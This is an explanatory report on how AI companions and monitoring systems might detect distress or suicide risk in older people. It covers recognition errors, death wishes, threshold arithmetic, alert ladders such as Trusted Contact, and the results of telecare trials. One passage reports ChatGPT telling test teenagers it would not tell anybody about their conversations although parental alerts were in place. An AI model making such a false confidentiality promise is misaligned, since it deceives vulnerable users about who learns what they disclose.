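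For *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026), Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues recorded 52 young adults doing memory and attention exercises with an on-screen assistant controlled by an experimenter. They compared these recordings with earlier ones of older adults, some of whom had mild cognitive impairment. They trained models to predict labels such as "relaxed" and "frustrated" from the words, sound and video. Models trained on older adults did no better than chance on young ones. Results were inconclusive for models trained on young adults and tested on older ones, which is closer to Ruth's situation.

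But models trained and tested on older adults did better than models trained and tested on young ones. Older people's emotions may therefore be no harder to infer if a developer has recordings of older people to train on. Fournier and colleagues also had more success across ages predicting how a person was evaluating the situation, including how able to cope they seemed, than predicting an emotion label. These results do not cover sadness, which was so rare in the young adults' recordings that annotators did not reliably agree on it.

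Some studies of depression in older voices are very small. The systematic review *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults* describes one with 28 healthy participants and four with depression. Another used a wearable microphone and found that depressed older adults spoke much less during the day. But a widow who lives alone may say little because nobody else is there.

Transcription errors add to errors in interpretation. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's Whisper on 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. Whisper made significantly more mistakes with the 25 who had dementia than with the 30 who had no impairment, but not with the 28 who had mild cognitive impairment. The larger of the two versions tested narrowed the gap for people with dementia. Loudness, voice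 quality and pauses helped predict the errors. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) tested speech recognition on older Dutch people talking to a chatbot for geriatric care and also found high error rates in some recordings.

Transcription errors can cause a false alarm, for example by dropping the "don't" from "I don't want to die", or hide a real emergency. Cohn and colleagues note that voice assistants often allow a fixed time for an answer, so they may interrupt someone who speaks slowly and process only half of the intended message.

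Users with hearing loss may answer a question that the companion did not ask. Someone who hears "harming yourself" as "warming yourself" may cheerfully say yes. People who miss a question also often smile and agree, so "I'm fine" may mean only that they did not hear it. Many people with hearing loss speak loudly, which software may score as anger.

A stroke can slur speech, weaken one side of the face or make words hard to find. Some survivors also cry or laugh without feeling sad or amused. A monitoring system can wrongly flag this crying as distress, and a system that relies on words may never flag a distressed user who can no longer find the words to say so.

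### Short answers, aches and grief

Text avoids problems with faces and voices, and the main recent comparison by age found no clear bias. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on transcripts of 555 people talking about stressful experiences, whom clinicians had also interviewed to diagnose psychiatric disorders. GPT-4.1 Mini, the most accurate model on depression, correctly classified 86% of people aged 18 to 44 and 93% of those aged 65 or over. But the older group had only 40 people. Only 14.6% of the whole sample had depression, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% of the time. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) cites other work in which language models' detection of depression from speech varied with age.

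In Zhu's study, when GPT-4.1 Mini missed anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, its written explanation often mentioned the symptoms but also coping, social support or an ability to carry on. The researchers warn that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If the pattern holds, though, a model may classify someone who describes weeks of sleepless nights as well because she adds that she mustn't grumble.

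*Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) found that language models lean towards "depression" when a text contains explicit words for it and away from it when the text does not. Grieving people often use those words, so a widow in normal mourning may be wrongly flagged as depressed. But treating bereavement as a full explanation risks missing depression that follows it.

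Some older people rarely talk about sadness and describe physical complaints instead. An old man who complains of his stomach, his back and his sleep may be depressed, but a detector that looks for emotional language will miss him. If the detector counts tiredness and poor sleep as warning signs, it will wrongly flag people whose symptoms come from arthritis, heart failure or a new prescription.

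Short replies are ambiguous. An older user who writes "Fine, thanks" may be withdrawn, have sore hands, or have always disliked chatting to machines. Software that treats brevity as a symptom will raise false alarms, but if it ignores brevity, a two-word reply gives it almost no other information about the user's welfare.

### Dementia, depression and the questionnaire

Withdrawal, loss of interest, slow thinking, poor concentration and disturbed sleep can come from depression or dementia. Depression can impair memory enough to resemble dementia, and many people have both. A monitor might detect that a user starts fewer conversations and loses the thread of them. Flagging this as depression could be a false positive, but attributing it all to dementia could miss a treatable depression. Counting expressions of distress is also unreliable, because a person with dementia may ask the same frightened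 question ten times in an hour, or forget by morning that they had a terrible night.

The questionnaires that supply the "right answers" for many detectors have the same problem. Five of the eight questions on the PHQ-8, the depression questionnaire used in the study of health plan telephone calls, ask about sleep, energy, appetite, concentration and slowed or restless movement. Each answer scores from zero to three. Someone with heart failure who sleeps badly, feels tired and moves slowly nearly every day scores nine. If they also have a poor appetite on several days, they reach ten, the usual cut-off for depression, without any low mood.

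In old age, illness pushes depression scores up, while reluctance to admit sadness pushes them down. The cut-off that best separates depressed from non-depressed people can therefore be higher or lower than for younger adults, depending on which effect is larger in the group. Researchers have to find it by comparing scores with clinical interviews of older people. They can also change the questions. The Geriatric Depression Scale, for example, leaves out most bodily symptoms. A model trained on uncorrected scores will learn their errors, and its accuracy figure will not show them.

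### "I'm ready to go"

Very old people often say what Ruth said. In *Death and the Oldest Old*, an interview study, most participants felt ready to die. One, who called herself "the lady in waiting", said "I'm ready to go". But another said "I wish I could snuff it" and felt in the way, and a third woke in the mornings and cried about still being here. For some, the feeling came and went with good and bad days.

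Researchers usually distinguish a passive death wish, such as feeling that life is no longer worth living, from an active one, in which a person has seriously considered suicide, made plans or taken steps. *Lifelong versus not lifelong death wishes in older adults without severe illness* cites pooled results from 11 European studies of 15,890 people, in which 6% of those aged 65 or over reported a death wish, with rates from 3% to 27% depending on the country. Suicidal thoughts are less common than a wish to die, according to *Rational Suicide, Euthanasia, and the Very Old*, so a system that treats every wish to die as an emergency will produce many false positives.

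Even clinicians cannot always tell passive readiness to die from suicidal intent, as *Exploring the concept of a "friendly relationship to death" in geriatric patients* acknowledges. *Understanding death wishes in later life* describes a continuum from passing thoughts to settled requests for assisted dying. People's own answers can also change. The participants in *Questioning the value of present life* had expressed a wish to die during recruitment. At the interview they all denied having one, yet described not waking up in the morning as an ideal way to die.

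It would be dangerous for a developer to reduce false alarms by teaching the software that old people mean nothing by talking about death. *Rational Suicide* describes the very old as the group that appears most vulnerable to dying by suicide in most countries, and suicide rates among older men are high in many countries. Calm language is weak evidence of safety. *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish* found considerable health problems among people who wanted to die but were not severely ill, and warns that the phrase "completed life" can obscure their struggles. Older people with death wishes also often go to a doctor without mentioning the wish.

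### GrandGuard and the cases that filters miss

General-purpose safety filters miss most risks of this kind. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 10,404 labelled prompts and replies covering 50 risks to older chatbot users, including self-harm, scams, falls and unsafe medicines. In one example, a user asks about the highest tower nearby and also says "I am so old and life feels meaningless." Five existing filters caught between 5.7% and 38.0% of the risky prompts.

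GrandGuard also tested ten chat models, mostly from 2025, on 500 risky prompts. The share of safe replies ranged from 22.6% for GPT-4.1 Mini to 89.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models could often recognise the danger but still replied unsafely. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, labelled 95.2% of the prompts unsafe when asked to classify them, but only 45.0% of its replies were safe. The audit of the mental health chatbot Ash suggested that a companion might respond well without a separate risk score, but GrandGuard is evidence that a general assistant may need an explicit check.

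However, the test was strict. A reply had to both acknowledge the age-related risk and avoid harm, and most of the replies that failed did one of the two. The prompts may also not resemble what older people type, because a language model wrote most of them.

GrandGuard also shows how easily correcting a filter can make it flag too much. After Fan and colleagues retrained one filter, Llama Guard 3, it caught 96.3% of risky prompts, and 96.1% of its flags were correct. When they left the synthetic safe examples out of the training, it still caught 96.5%, but only 52.3% of its flags were correct because it had learned to flag nearly everything.

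The definition of risk contributes to this misreading. A prompt counts as unsafe if the user is identifiably old and the request matches a listed risk without mentioning precautions. A fit 70-year-old electrician's question about repairing a ceiling light in the dark could therefore count as unsafe. Fan and colleagues advise developers to treat age as one cue among several, since a filter that equates old age with frailty will misclassify many older people who are not frail.

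### Why someone is talking to a companion at midnight

Behaviour that looks alarming in a log can come from consideration for others. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Humans Don't Feel Like an Option*, interviewed 18 people aged 50 to 77 who had used chatbots for emotional support. Some turned to AI late at night because their friends were asleep. Others feared being a burden. One, a 77-year-old who lived alone, called complaining to her son "the last thing I want to do". Some wanted to save face in front of friends and neighbours. Several talked to people they knew about light or settled matters but not heavier ones.

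A monitor that treats midnight use as a sign of crisis would misjudge people who turn to the companion at that hour only to avoid disturbing their friends. Older users may also filter what they tell their families. A son who says his mother seems cheerful may have heard only her good news, so his opinion is a poor check on a detector. Her conversations with the companion may contain mostly bad news, leading it to overestimate how bleak her life is. Shi and colleagues recruited only people who already confided in AI, through a single community organisation, so the study cannot show how common these motives are among older people generally.

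### What it would take to understand Ruth

To interpret "ready to go" correctly, a system or a person would need to know:

- what she actually said, from the recording or from a transcript that marks doubtful words;
- which question she thought she was answering;
- what came just before, such as talk of bed, a suitcase, pain or her late husband;
- whether she says it every night;
- whether hearing loss, Parkinson's disease, a stroke, dementia or a new medicine affects how she sounds and replies;
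- what has changed lately, including a death, a fall or a diagnosis;
- whether she intends to end her life, and if so how and when.

The companion may have the recording and the last few minutes of conversation that night without keeping a long-term file on Ruth. To learn about her habits, health and recent losses, it needs either stored information or someone who knows her. Only Ruth can say what she intends, so the companion has to ask her, slowly and clearly enough for her to hear, and then check that it has understood her answer.

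She may still conceal the truth, or feel differently by morning. Her frankness may also depend on who she thinks will find out. One of Shi's interviewees, a 76-year-old woman who lived alone, valued AI because she did not have to worry that it would tell anyone her secrets.

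## How a score becomes an alert

Suppose software gives Ruth's message "ready to go" a risk score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system acts only if the score reaches a threshold that the provider has chosen. It would flag Ruth at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. A lower threshold catches more people in danger, but it also flags more people who only mean they are going to bed.

Catching more of the people at risk can mean wrongly flagging many others. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* describes a model that used hospital records to predict suicidal behaviour among 7,560 people with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed it. With a very low threshold, the model caught 47 of the 52 but also flagged 3,914 other patients. A higher threshold caught 19 and wrongly flagged 751, and the strictest caught one and wrongly flagged 75.

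### The ladder of responses

A provider can set several thresholds, because a flag can lead to anything from a gentle question to a police car. The possible responses form a ladder:

1. The companion asks a question, such as "Ready to go where?"
2. It shows or reads out a helpline number.
3. An employee reads the conversation.
4. The company notifies someone the user has named.
5. The company contacts the emergency services or the police.

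The first two are in-chat responses. From the third upwards, somebody else learns about the user.

Giving a user a helpline number barely intrudes on their privacy, but many people never call. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites a US survey in which only 6% of people in serious distress had used 988, the national crisis line, for themselves.

OpenAI uses most of these steps. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations, trained staff assess them in context, and a small share go on to a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". For users who may harm themselves, the document describes helplines, encouragement to talk to someone and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help.

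### The arithmetic for a million users

The base rate below comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that around 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Counting all of these people, and nobody else, as in crisis is a simplification. The other figures are illustrative.

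Of 1,000,000 users, then, 1,500 are in crisis this week and 998,500 are not. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 1,350 of the 1,500. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of everyone else, which is 9,985 people. That makes 11,335 flags, about 12% of them real. If specificity is 97%, the false flags rise to 29,955 and only about 4% of all flags are real. Specificity could easily be two points lower for users of Ruth's age, who often speak calmly about death.

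Now add a human reviewer who recognises 90% of the real cases and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

| Detector's specificity | Human review? | Users whose conversations staff read | Alerts sent | Real cases among the alerts | Share real | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | No | 0 | 11,335 | 1,350 | 12% | 150 |
| 97% | No | 0 | 31,305 | 1,350 | 4% | 150 |
| 99% | Yes | 11,335 | 2,214 | 1,215 | 55% | 285 |
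| 97% | Yes | 31,305 | 4,211 | 1,215 | 29% | 285 |

With the better detector, human review raises the share of alerts that are real from 12% to 55%. To do this, staff must read the conversations of 11,335 people, nearly nine in ten of whom were never in crisis. A company that promises families reliable alerts will therefore find it harder to promise users that nobody reads their chats. Review also misses another 135 people who were in danger.

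Reviewers have more to read as the number of users grows. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. At the same rates, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about ten million people every week. A provider of that size needs a stricter detector, or must review only some of its users.

OpenAI's detector may well be stricter, because a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of users could hardly, on its own, measure something that affects 0.15% of them. With 99.9% specificity and the same sensitivity, 57% of flags would be correct before any human review. But raising specificity usually means missing more real cases, as it did for the patients with multiple sclerosis. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off in a footnote: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." (Recall is another name for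 sensitivity.) OpenAI does not give either error rate.

The table may overstate how well a reviewer would perform. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's, but both judge the same words, so a sentence that misleads the software may also mislead the reviewer. Experts also disagree with one another. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Checking flags is a different task, but this result gives no reason to expect that reviewers would easily reach 90%.

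The weekly error adds up for a single user. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users each week at random, each has a 41% chance of at least one false flag in a year. At 3% a week, the chance is 79%. Real errors would not be random, though, because one user might set off a flag every night with the same phrase while another never does.

### What a "real" flag means

In this calculation, a flag is correct if the user is in crisis now. Predicting who will attempt suicide, or die by it, is much harder. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) modelled predictions for patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, a group at unusually high risk. They estimated about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction of a death within a year, and about 4,600 for each correct prediction of a death within a day. The one-day figure is higher because fewer people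 die in a day, and a flagged patient who dies three months later counts as a false alarm.

More data and better software have not solved the problem of false alarms. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, most of which used health records, and found sensitivity of 45% to 82% and specificity of 91% to 95%. It calculated that an algorithm with about this accuracy, used to predict suicide in the general population over a year, would be right in 0.1% of its flags. A companion AI has the user's own words from that evening, which a health record lacks, but suicide is still rare.

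*Suicide risk and REDCap* reports on an ongoing suicide-prevention trial in which 69 participants set off 200 alerts. A clinician thought 125 of these called for contact. Staff made up to three attempts to reach the participant and succeeded in 89 cases, but failed in the other 36 even though the trial had clinicians ready to make the calls. They assessed the risk as low in 83 of the 89 cases, intermediate in five and high in one. Someone at low acute risk may still be glad of a call. These participants had joined a suicide-prevention study, so a companion for the general public would probably find a smaller share of people in danger.

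### Trusted Contact

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to introduce in May 2026, covers the ladder up to the named contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. An adult user opts in by naming one other adult in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role, and must accept within a week. Otherwise the feature stays off.
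3. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they detect it, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers are concerned too, the contact gets a brief email, text or app notification. It explains that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks the contact to check in and links to advice. It contains no transcript and no details of the chat.

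The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. The arrangement is voluntary, unlike China's compulsory emergency contacts.

The design protects the user in two ways. Ruth would have chosen her daughter in advance, when she was calm, and her daughter would not see what she had said. But a notice that mentions only self-harm gives her daughter no way to tell that "ready to go" was Ruth's nightly joke, which she might have recognised at once in context. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

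The warning goes out before human review, based only on the software's assessment. If all the users in the illustrative million had enrolled, 9,985 people who were not in crisis would be warned that their contact might be notified, although reviewers would then stop about nine in ten of those notices to contacts. The warning would alarm or insult some of these people, but it would give others a useful chance to ring their contact and explain.

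Few people may reach this stage. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter asked colleagues who used ChatGPT whether it had ever told them about Trusted Contact, and none said it had. A producer then opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature during set-up. When she asked about it by name, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told the reporter that adoption was good but gave no numbers. It also said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts, but that is a bad time to have to fill in a form and wait for a friend to accept.

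When NPR reported on Trusted Contact in September, the feature did not work in ChatGPT's voice mode, so it would not have covered an older person who relied on voice because typing was difficult. OpenAI was working on adding voice support.

Suicide-prevention specialists gave NPR mixed opinions. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had lived through suicidal crises wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that the option would reach people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because those who seriously consider suicide often believe they are a burden. Several of the older people Shi and colleagues interviewed confided in AI because they feared being a burden, so they might be among the least likely to name a contact.

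### Two alerts from 450 prompts

OpenAI has been sending alerts to parents for longer than to adults' contacts, and outsiders have tested the parental alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts through accounts registered to teenagers, before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) covers the 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of these warranted a crisis resource, and parents' accounts received two alerts across all 450.

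In separate tests on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, conversations of up to an hour produced no alerts. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), who worked on the project, counts four alerts across the wider testing, all from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. The Youth AI Safety Institute infers in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on the severity of what the teenager says.

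OpenAI disputes the findings. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company said much of the alert testing took place before the parent's and teenager's accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours while it checks identities. OpenAI says it has committed to notifying parents within an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert. The linking delay may explain some of the missing alerts on new accounts, but OpenAI has not published figures that would show how many.

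The test produced two alerts from 450 prompts, which shows that someone can discuss suicide at length on a monitored account without an alert going out. It doesn't show that the system misses 99.6% of crises, because many prompts can belong to one conversation, and a prompt that warrants a helpline number does not always warrant a message to a parent. The testers were also adults playing teenagers, and a test made up of worrying prompts can't measure how often ordinary chats cause false alerts.

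That much is relevant to adults because Trusted Contact also combines automated detection with human review. But the test can't give an error rate for adults, because nobody in it used Trusted Contact, the thresholds may differ, and an 81-year-old certainly words things differently. If the Institute is right about the role of user history, such a system could also miss a new user's first disclosure. Keeping longer records is the obvious remedy, but it would make any promise not to build a baseline harder to keep.

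Tech Times UK quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that during such conversations ChatGPT would tell the teenager it was "not going to tell anybody about your conversations". On an account with parental alerts, that promise is false, because the provider has arranged for parents to be alerted.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

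One of the cases it cites shows how hard that is to check. A Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the child's life, or it may have put a man in custody for nearly two months over messages that would read differently with the replies included.

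OpenAI has not published how often its detectors, reviewers, contact notices or police referrals are wrong. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, but that figure does not include warnings the company sent out. A first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), and Rijo points out that OpenAI has not listed the measures the report will contain.

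### What a false alert can do

A police visit carries the most serious risk. In the United States, people often call 911 about mental health crises that need no immediate medical treatment. According to *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, these calls often bring the police, and some end in arrests, injuries or shootings. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* cites US data from December 2022 in which 21% of deaths involving police also involved mental illness or a substance use disorder. It also reports that most social service providers interviewed in one Chicago study would call 911 only as a last resort.

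*Who you gonna call?*, an Australian study of police reports, describes police involvement in mental health crises as often necessary and sometimes beneficial. It also cites a finding that 85% of fatal police shootings of people with mental illness involved a weapon and a failure to follow instructions. Ruth is unlikely to be armed, but she could easily fail to hear an instruction shouted through the door.

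Being assessed can itself harm people. Teismann and colleagues point out that psychiatric patients with a high-risk label may have trauma treatment postponed or their movements restricted, although about 95% of such patients never die by suicide. An older person may also lose her family's confidence that she can live alone. A daughter who receives two alarming notices in a month may begin to doubt it, and may keep doubting even after she learns that both were mistakes.

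An alert may also make people less willing to confide in others or seek help afterwards. In *Reconsidering calling 911*, Legha (2024) argues from professional and personal experience that police involvement leaves shame and lasting wounds, which keep people from seeking care later. That is an opinion piece, and the rest of this evidence mostly concerns people who really were unwell. Nobody appears to have followed older people whom a companion wrongly reported. But Teismann and colleagues estimate that 50% to 60% of people affected by suicidal thoughts or behaviour already do not tell others.

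### What a missed alert can do

At worst, a missed alert results in a death that someone might have prevented. According to Fowler, OpenAI faces at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled delusions or contributed to self-harm or suicide. A California court has grouped several mental health cases into one proceeding. The allegations concern what the chatbot told users as well as whether anyone was warned.

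A low score can do harm even if no alert was likely. In one meta-analysis that Teismann and colleagues describe, 44% of the psychiatric patients who died by suicide had not been in the high-risk group. Clinicians usually do little for patients they class as low risk, so someone who needs help may not get it. Under England's guideline on self-harm, clinicians should therefore not use low, medium and high risk categories to decide who is offered treatment.

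Relatives can make the same mistake. A son who knows that his mother's companion sends alerts may take a month without one as proof that she is well, and call her less often. The Youth AI Safety Institute has the same concern about parents. If a family stops asking questions because they have an alert system, and it rarely fires, they could end up knowing less than they would without it.

Some cases would be missed at any threshold. Between 11% and 17% of people who have attempted suicide report having no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. Others act soon after deciding, so even a review that takes less than an hour may come too late.

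### Why each response needs its own threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the user is in danger, *B* the good a response does if she is, and *C* the harm it does if she is not. Responding is worthwhile on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). The more harm a mistaken response does relative to the good a correct one does, the surer the provider should be before responding.

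The weights in this example are invented. If a needless question in the chat does one two-hundredth as much harm as a needed one does good, the companion should ask whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.5%. If a mistaken notice to a daughter does a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for notifying her is 20%. If a mistaken police visit does as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold for requesting one is 50%.

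With these weights, the unreviewed flags in the table, at 12% or 4%, would justify asking the user a question but not notifying the family. After review, a 55% probability of danger would justify notifying the family and only just justify calling the police. With the weaker detector, the 29% probability would still justify notifying the family but not calling the police. Even this overstates what the provider can justify, because 55% is an average. Some of the people flagged will have a much lower probability of being in danger, and the rule applies to each person separately.

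Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, make a version of this argument against abandoning prediction altogether. They cite an economic study of US primary care that found a programme of safety planning and telephone calls would be cost-effective even if only 0.8% of the patients flagged went on to attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the figure would have to be 1.7%. They argue that a low positive predictive value may not matter much if the response is harmless and helps in other ways. They also acknowledge the risk of alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding after too many false alerts, a problem carers know from fall sensors.

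Spittal and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about prediction, and would assess the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm, whatever their score. Both positions support much the same first response from a companion. If a question places almost no burden on the user, the companion can ask it whenever a remark is unclear, without waiting for a high score. The positions differ on stronger responses, where a mistake can send a stranger to the user's home. For those responses, the critics of prediction have the better case, at least until a provider publishes error rates that would justify the risk.

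Asking users first could also leave reviewers with fewer conversations to read. If answers from Ruth and other users ruled out nine in ten of the false flags and kept nine in ten of the real ones, reviewers would have 2,214 conversations to read instead of 11,335. Those rates are optimistic, because people in danger may hide it and people who are hard of hearing may mishear the question.

The formula doesn't specify who decides the values of *B* and *C*. Ruth may fear losing her independence more than dying, while her daughter may accept any number of false alarms to prevent one death. The company also has to consider lawsuits over missed cases. Seyedsalehi and Fazel suggest that clinicians might require a higher probability before referring a patient with plenty of social support. By the same reasoning, a companion would act at a lower probability for someone who lives alone, so the most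 isolated people would receive the most false alerts.

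## What home monitoring of older people has shown

Councils, care companies and families received alerts about older people living alone long before machines could hold a conversation. Companion AI providers publish very little about whether their alerts prevent harm or how people behave once they know a device reports on them, but researchers have studied both questions in earlier kinds of home monitoring.

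### From pendants to microphones

A pendant alarm is a button on a cord or wristband that connects the wearer to a call centre. About 1.5 million people in the UK already had one when *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) tested newer telecare devices. A pendant senses only a press of the button, so it intrudes little on privacy, but it is useless if the wearer can't or won't press it. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which 80% of people who fell did not or could not activate their alarm.

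In the late 1990s, researchers began to explore sensors that work without anyone pressing a button, according to *Progress Achieved, Landmarks, and Future Concerns in Biomedical and Health Informatics*. These sensors detect movement in a room, a door opening or weight on a bed, and software compares the pattern with the resident's usual day. Some systems in the review *Factors Affecting Clinician Readiness to Adopt Smart Home Technology* also tracked water use, kettle use and toilet visits.

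Other devices are built to detect falls. A worn detector measures the body's acceleration. A depth camera measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, so it can record a person's shape and position without taking an ordinary picture. Audio monitors detect a thud or a cry, but their microphones can also pick up phone calls.

| Device | What it senses | What software or staff infer | Who usually hears first |
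|---|---|---|---|
| Pendant alarm | A button press | The wearer wants help | A call centre |
| Motion, door, bed and chair sensors | Movement, an open door, weight on a mat | Inactivity, a bad night, missed meals, wandering | A monitoring centre, a relative or a care worker |
| Worn fall detector | Acceleration | A fall | A monitoring centre |
| Depth camera | Distance to each surface in view | Posture, or a person on the floor | Care staff or a monitoring centre |
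| Microphone | Sounds in the room | A fall or a call for help | Care staff or a monitoring centre |

In Northern Ireland, a telecare team receives the sensor alerts and either makes a phone call or sends the emergency services, according to *Telecare Service Use in Northern Ireland* (Al-Obaidi, Jirjees and colleagues, 2022). English services vary more. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues, 2025) evaluated sensors in three councils, under pseudonyms. In Riverbourne, a professional team reviewed the data and contacted relatives. In Eastvale, the supplier handled urgent alerts such as falls, but relatives had to watch for gradual changes. In Steelgate, a home care company and council staff did the long-term monitoring.

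The data also had uses that residents may not have expected. Social care staff used it to decide how much help a person needed. One resident got less help at mealtimes after the sensor data suggested the resident could prepare food if prompted. A care company wanted more paid hours for a client who supposedly stayed up until 2 am, but the sensors showed the client in bed at 11 pm. One family was distressed because they felt staff "prioritized the data over other things" and underestimated the danger of their grandmother's wandering. Relatives and council staff also used the sensors to check how long care workers stayed, which made some of the workers uneasy.

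### Hospital, care homes and worry

The largest trial in this field, England's Whole Systems Demonstrator, recruited 2,600 people with social care needs, whose average age was 75. Steventon and colleagues randomly assigned whole general practices to telecare or usual care. The telecare group got a base unit, a pendant and an average of about four other devices, which sent alerts to a monitoring centre. Usual care could include a pendant too, so the trial mostly measured what the automatic sensors added.

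Over 12 months, 46.8% of the telecare group and 49.2% of the comparison group went into hospital. This difference could have been due to chance. It became statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for one set of differences between the groups, but not when they used a different measure of risk. The groups had almost identical rates of death (8.7% against 8.9%) and of moving into a care home (3.1% against 3.2%).

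The trial's results were compatible with a relative reduction in hospital admissions of up to 12.9%, less than the 17.5% that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The trial was a weaker test of whether telecare keeps people out of care homes, because few participants in either group moved into one. Fewer than a quarter of the telecare group had a fall detector.

A later English trial, ATTILA, recruited people who were much more likely to need a care home (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*). The researchers randomly assigned 495 people with dementia or suspected dementia to a full package of devices or a basic one, which contained at most a pendant and detectors for smoke and carbon monoxide. By chance, the full-package group was more able to manage daily life at the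 start. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that its members moved into care at a 16% lower rate, but the plausible range was from 37% lower to 12% higher.

Fewer people with the full package moved because they could no longer manage daily tasks (14 against 29), but more moved because of worries about their safety (12 against 4). The sensors may have revealed risks that families had not known about, leading them to decide that home was too dangerous. The trial did not test that explanation, and the numbers are small, but the result suggests that monitoring can shorten someone's time at home as well as extend it.

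People with the full package also rated their own quality of life lower. Over two years, the difference was equivalent to losing a little over five weeks of full health. Ratings by people answering on their behalf showed no such difference, and the change in participants' own scores since the start of the trial did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial is therefore weak evidence that monitoring made people unhappier, and it provides no evidence that monitoring made them happier. Many homes did not receive the devices that the assessment had recommended, which Howard and colleagues describe as normal in English social care.

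The most favourable trial result came from Australia. Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life*, tested a system that spent 21 days learning each resident's routine and then marked departures from it as "unexpected" or "very unexpected". The resident, the family and the care provider could see the results. After six months, monitored people scored 0.045 points higher on a measure of care-related quality of life with a maximum of 1. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 0.08. By 12 months the difference was smaller and no longer significant, and monitoring had no significant effect on depression at either point. Only 130 of the 195 people in the trial contributed to the analysis, and most of the 12-month surveys took place during the pandemic.

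*A systematic review of gerontechnologies to support aging in place* (2024) found four studies in which home monitoring made people feel safer. Relatives are sometimes more positive about monitoring than older people are. In a study of one wireless system, 76.5% of family carers considered it useful for safety if the older person fell, compared with 34.8% of the older people. Older people and carers gave similarly high ratings to another system. A larger review, *Benefits and barriers associated with the use of smart home health technologies*, found that 115 of 163 articles mentioned continuous monitoring as a benefit, though an article can mention a benefit without measuring it.

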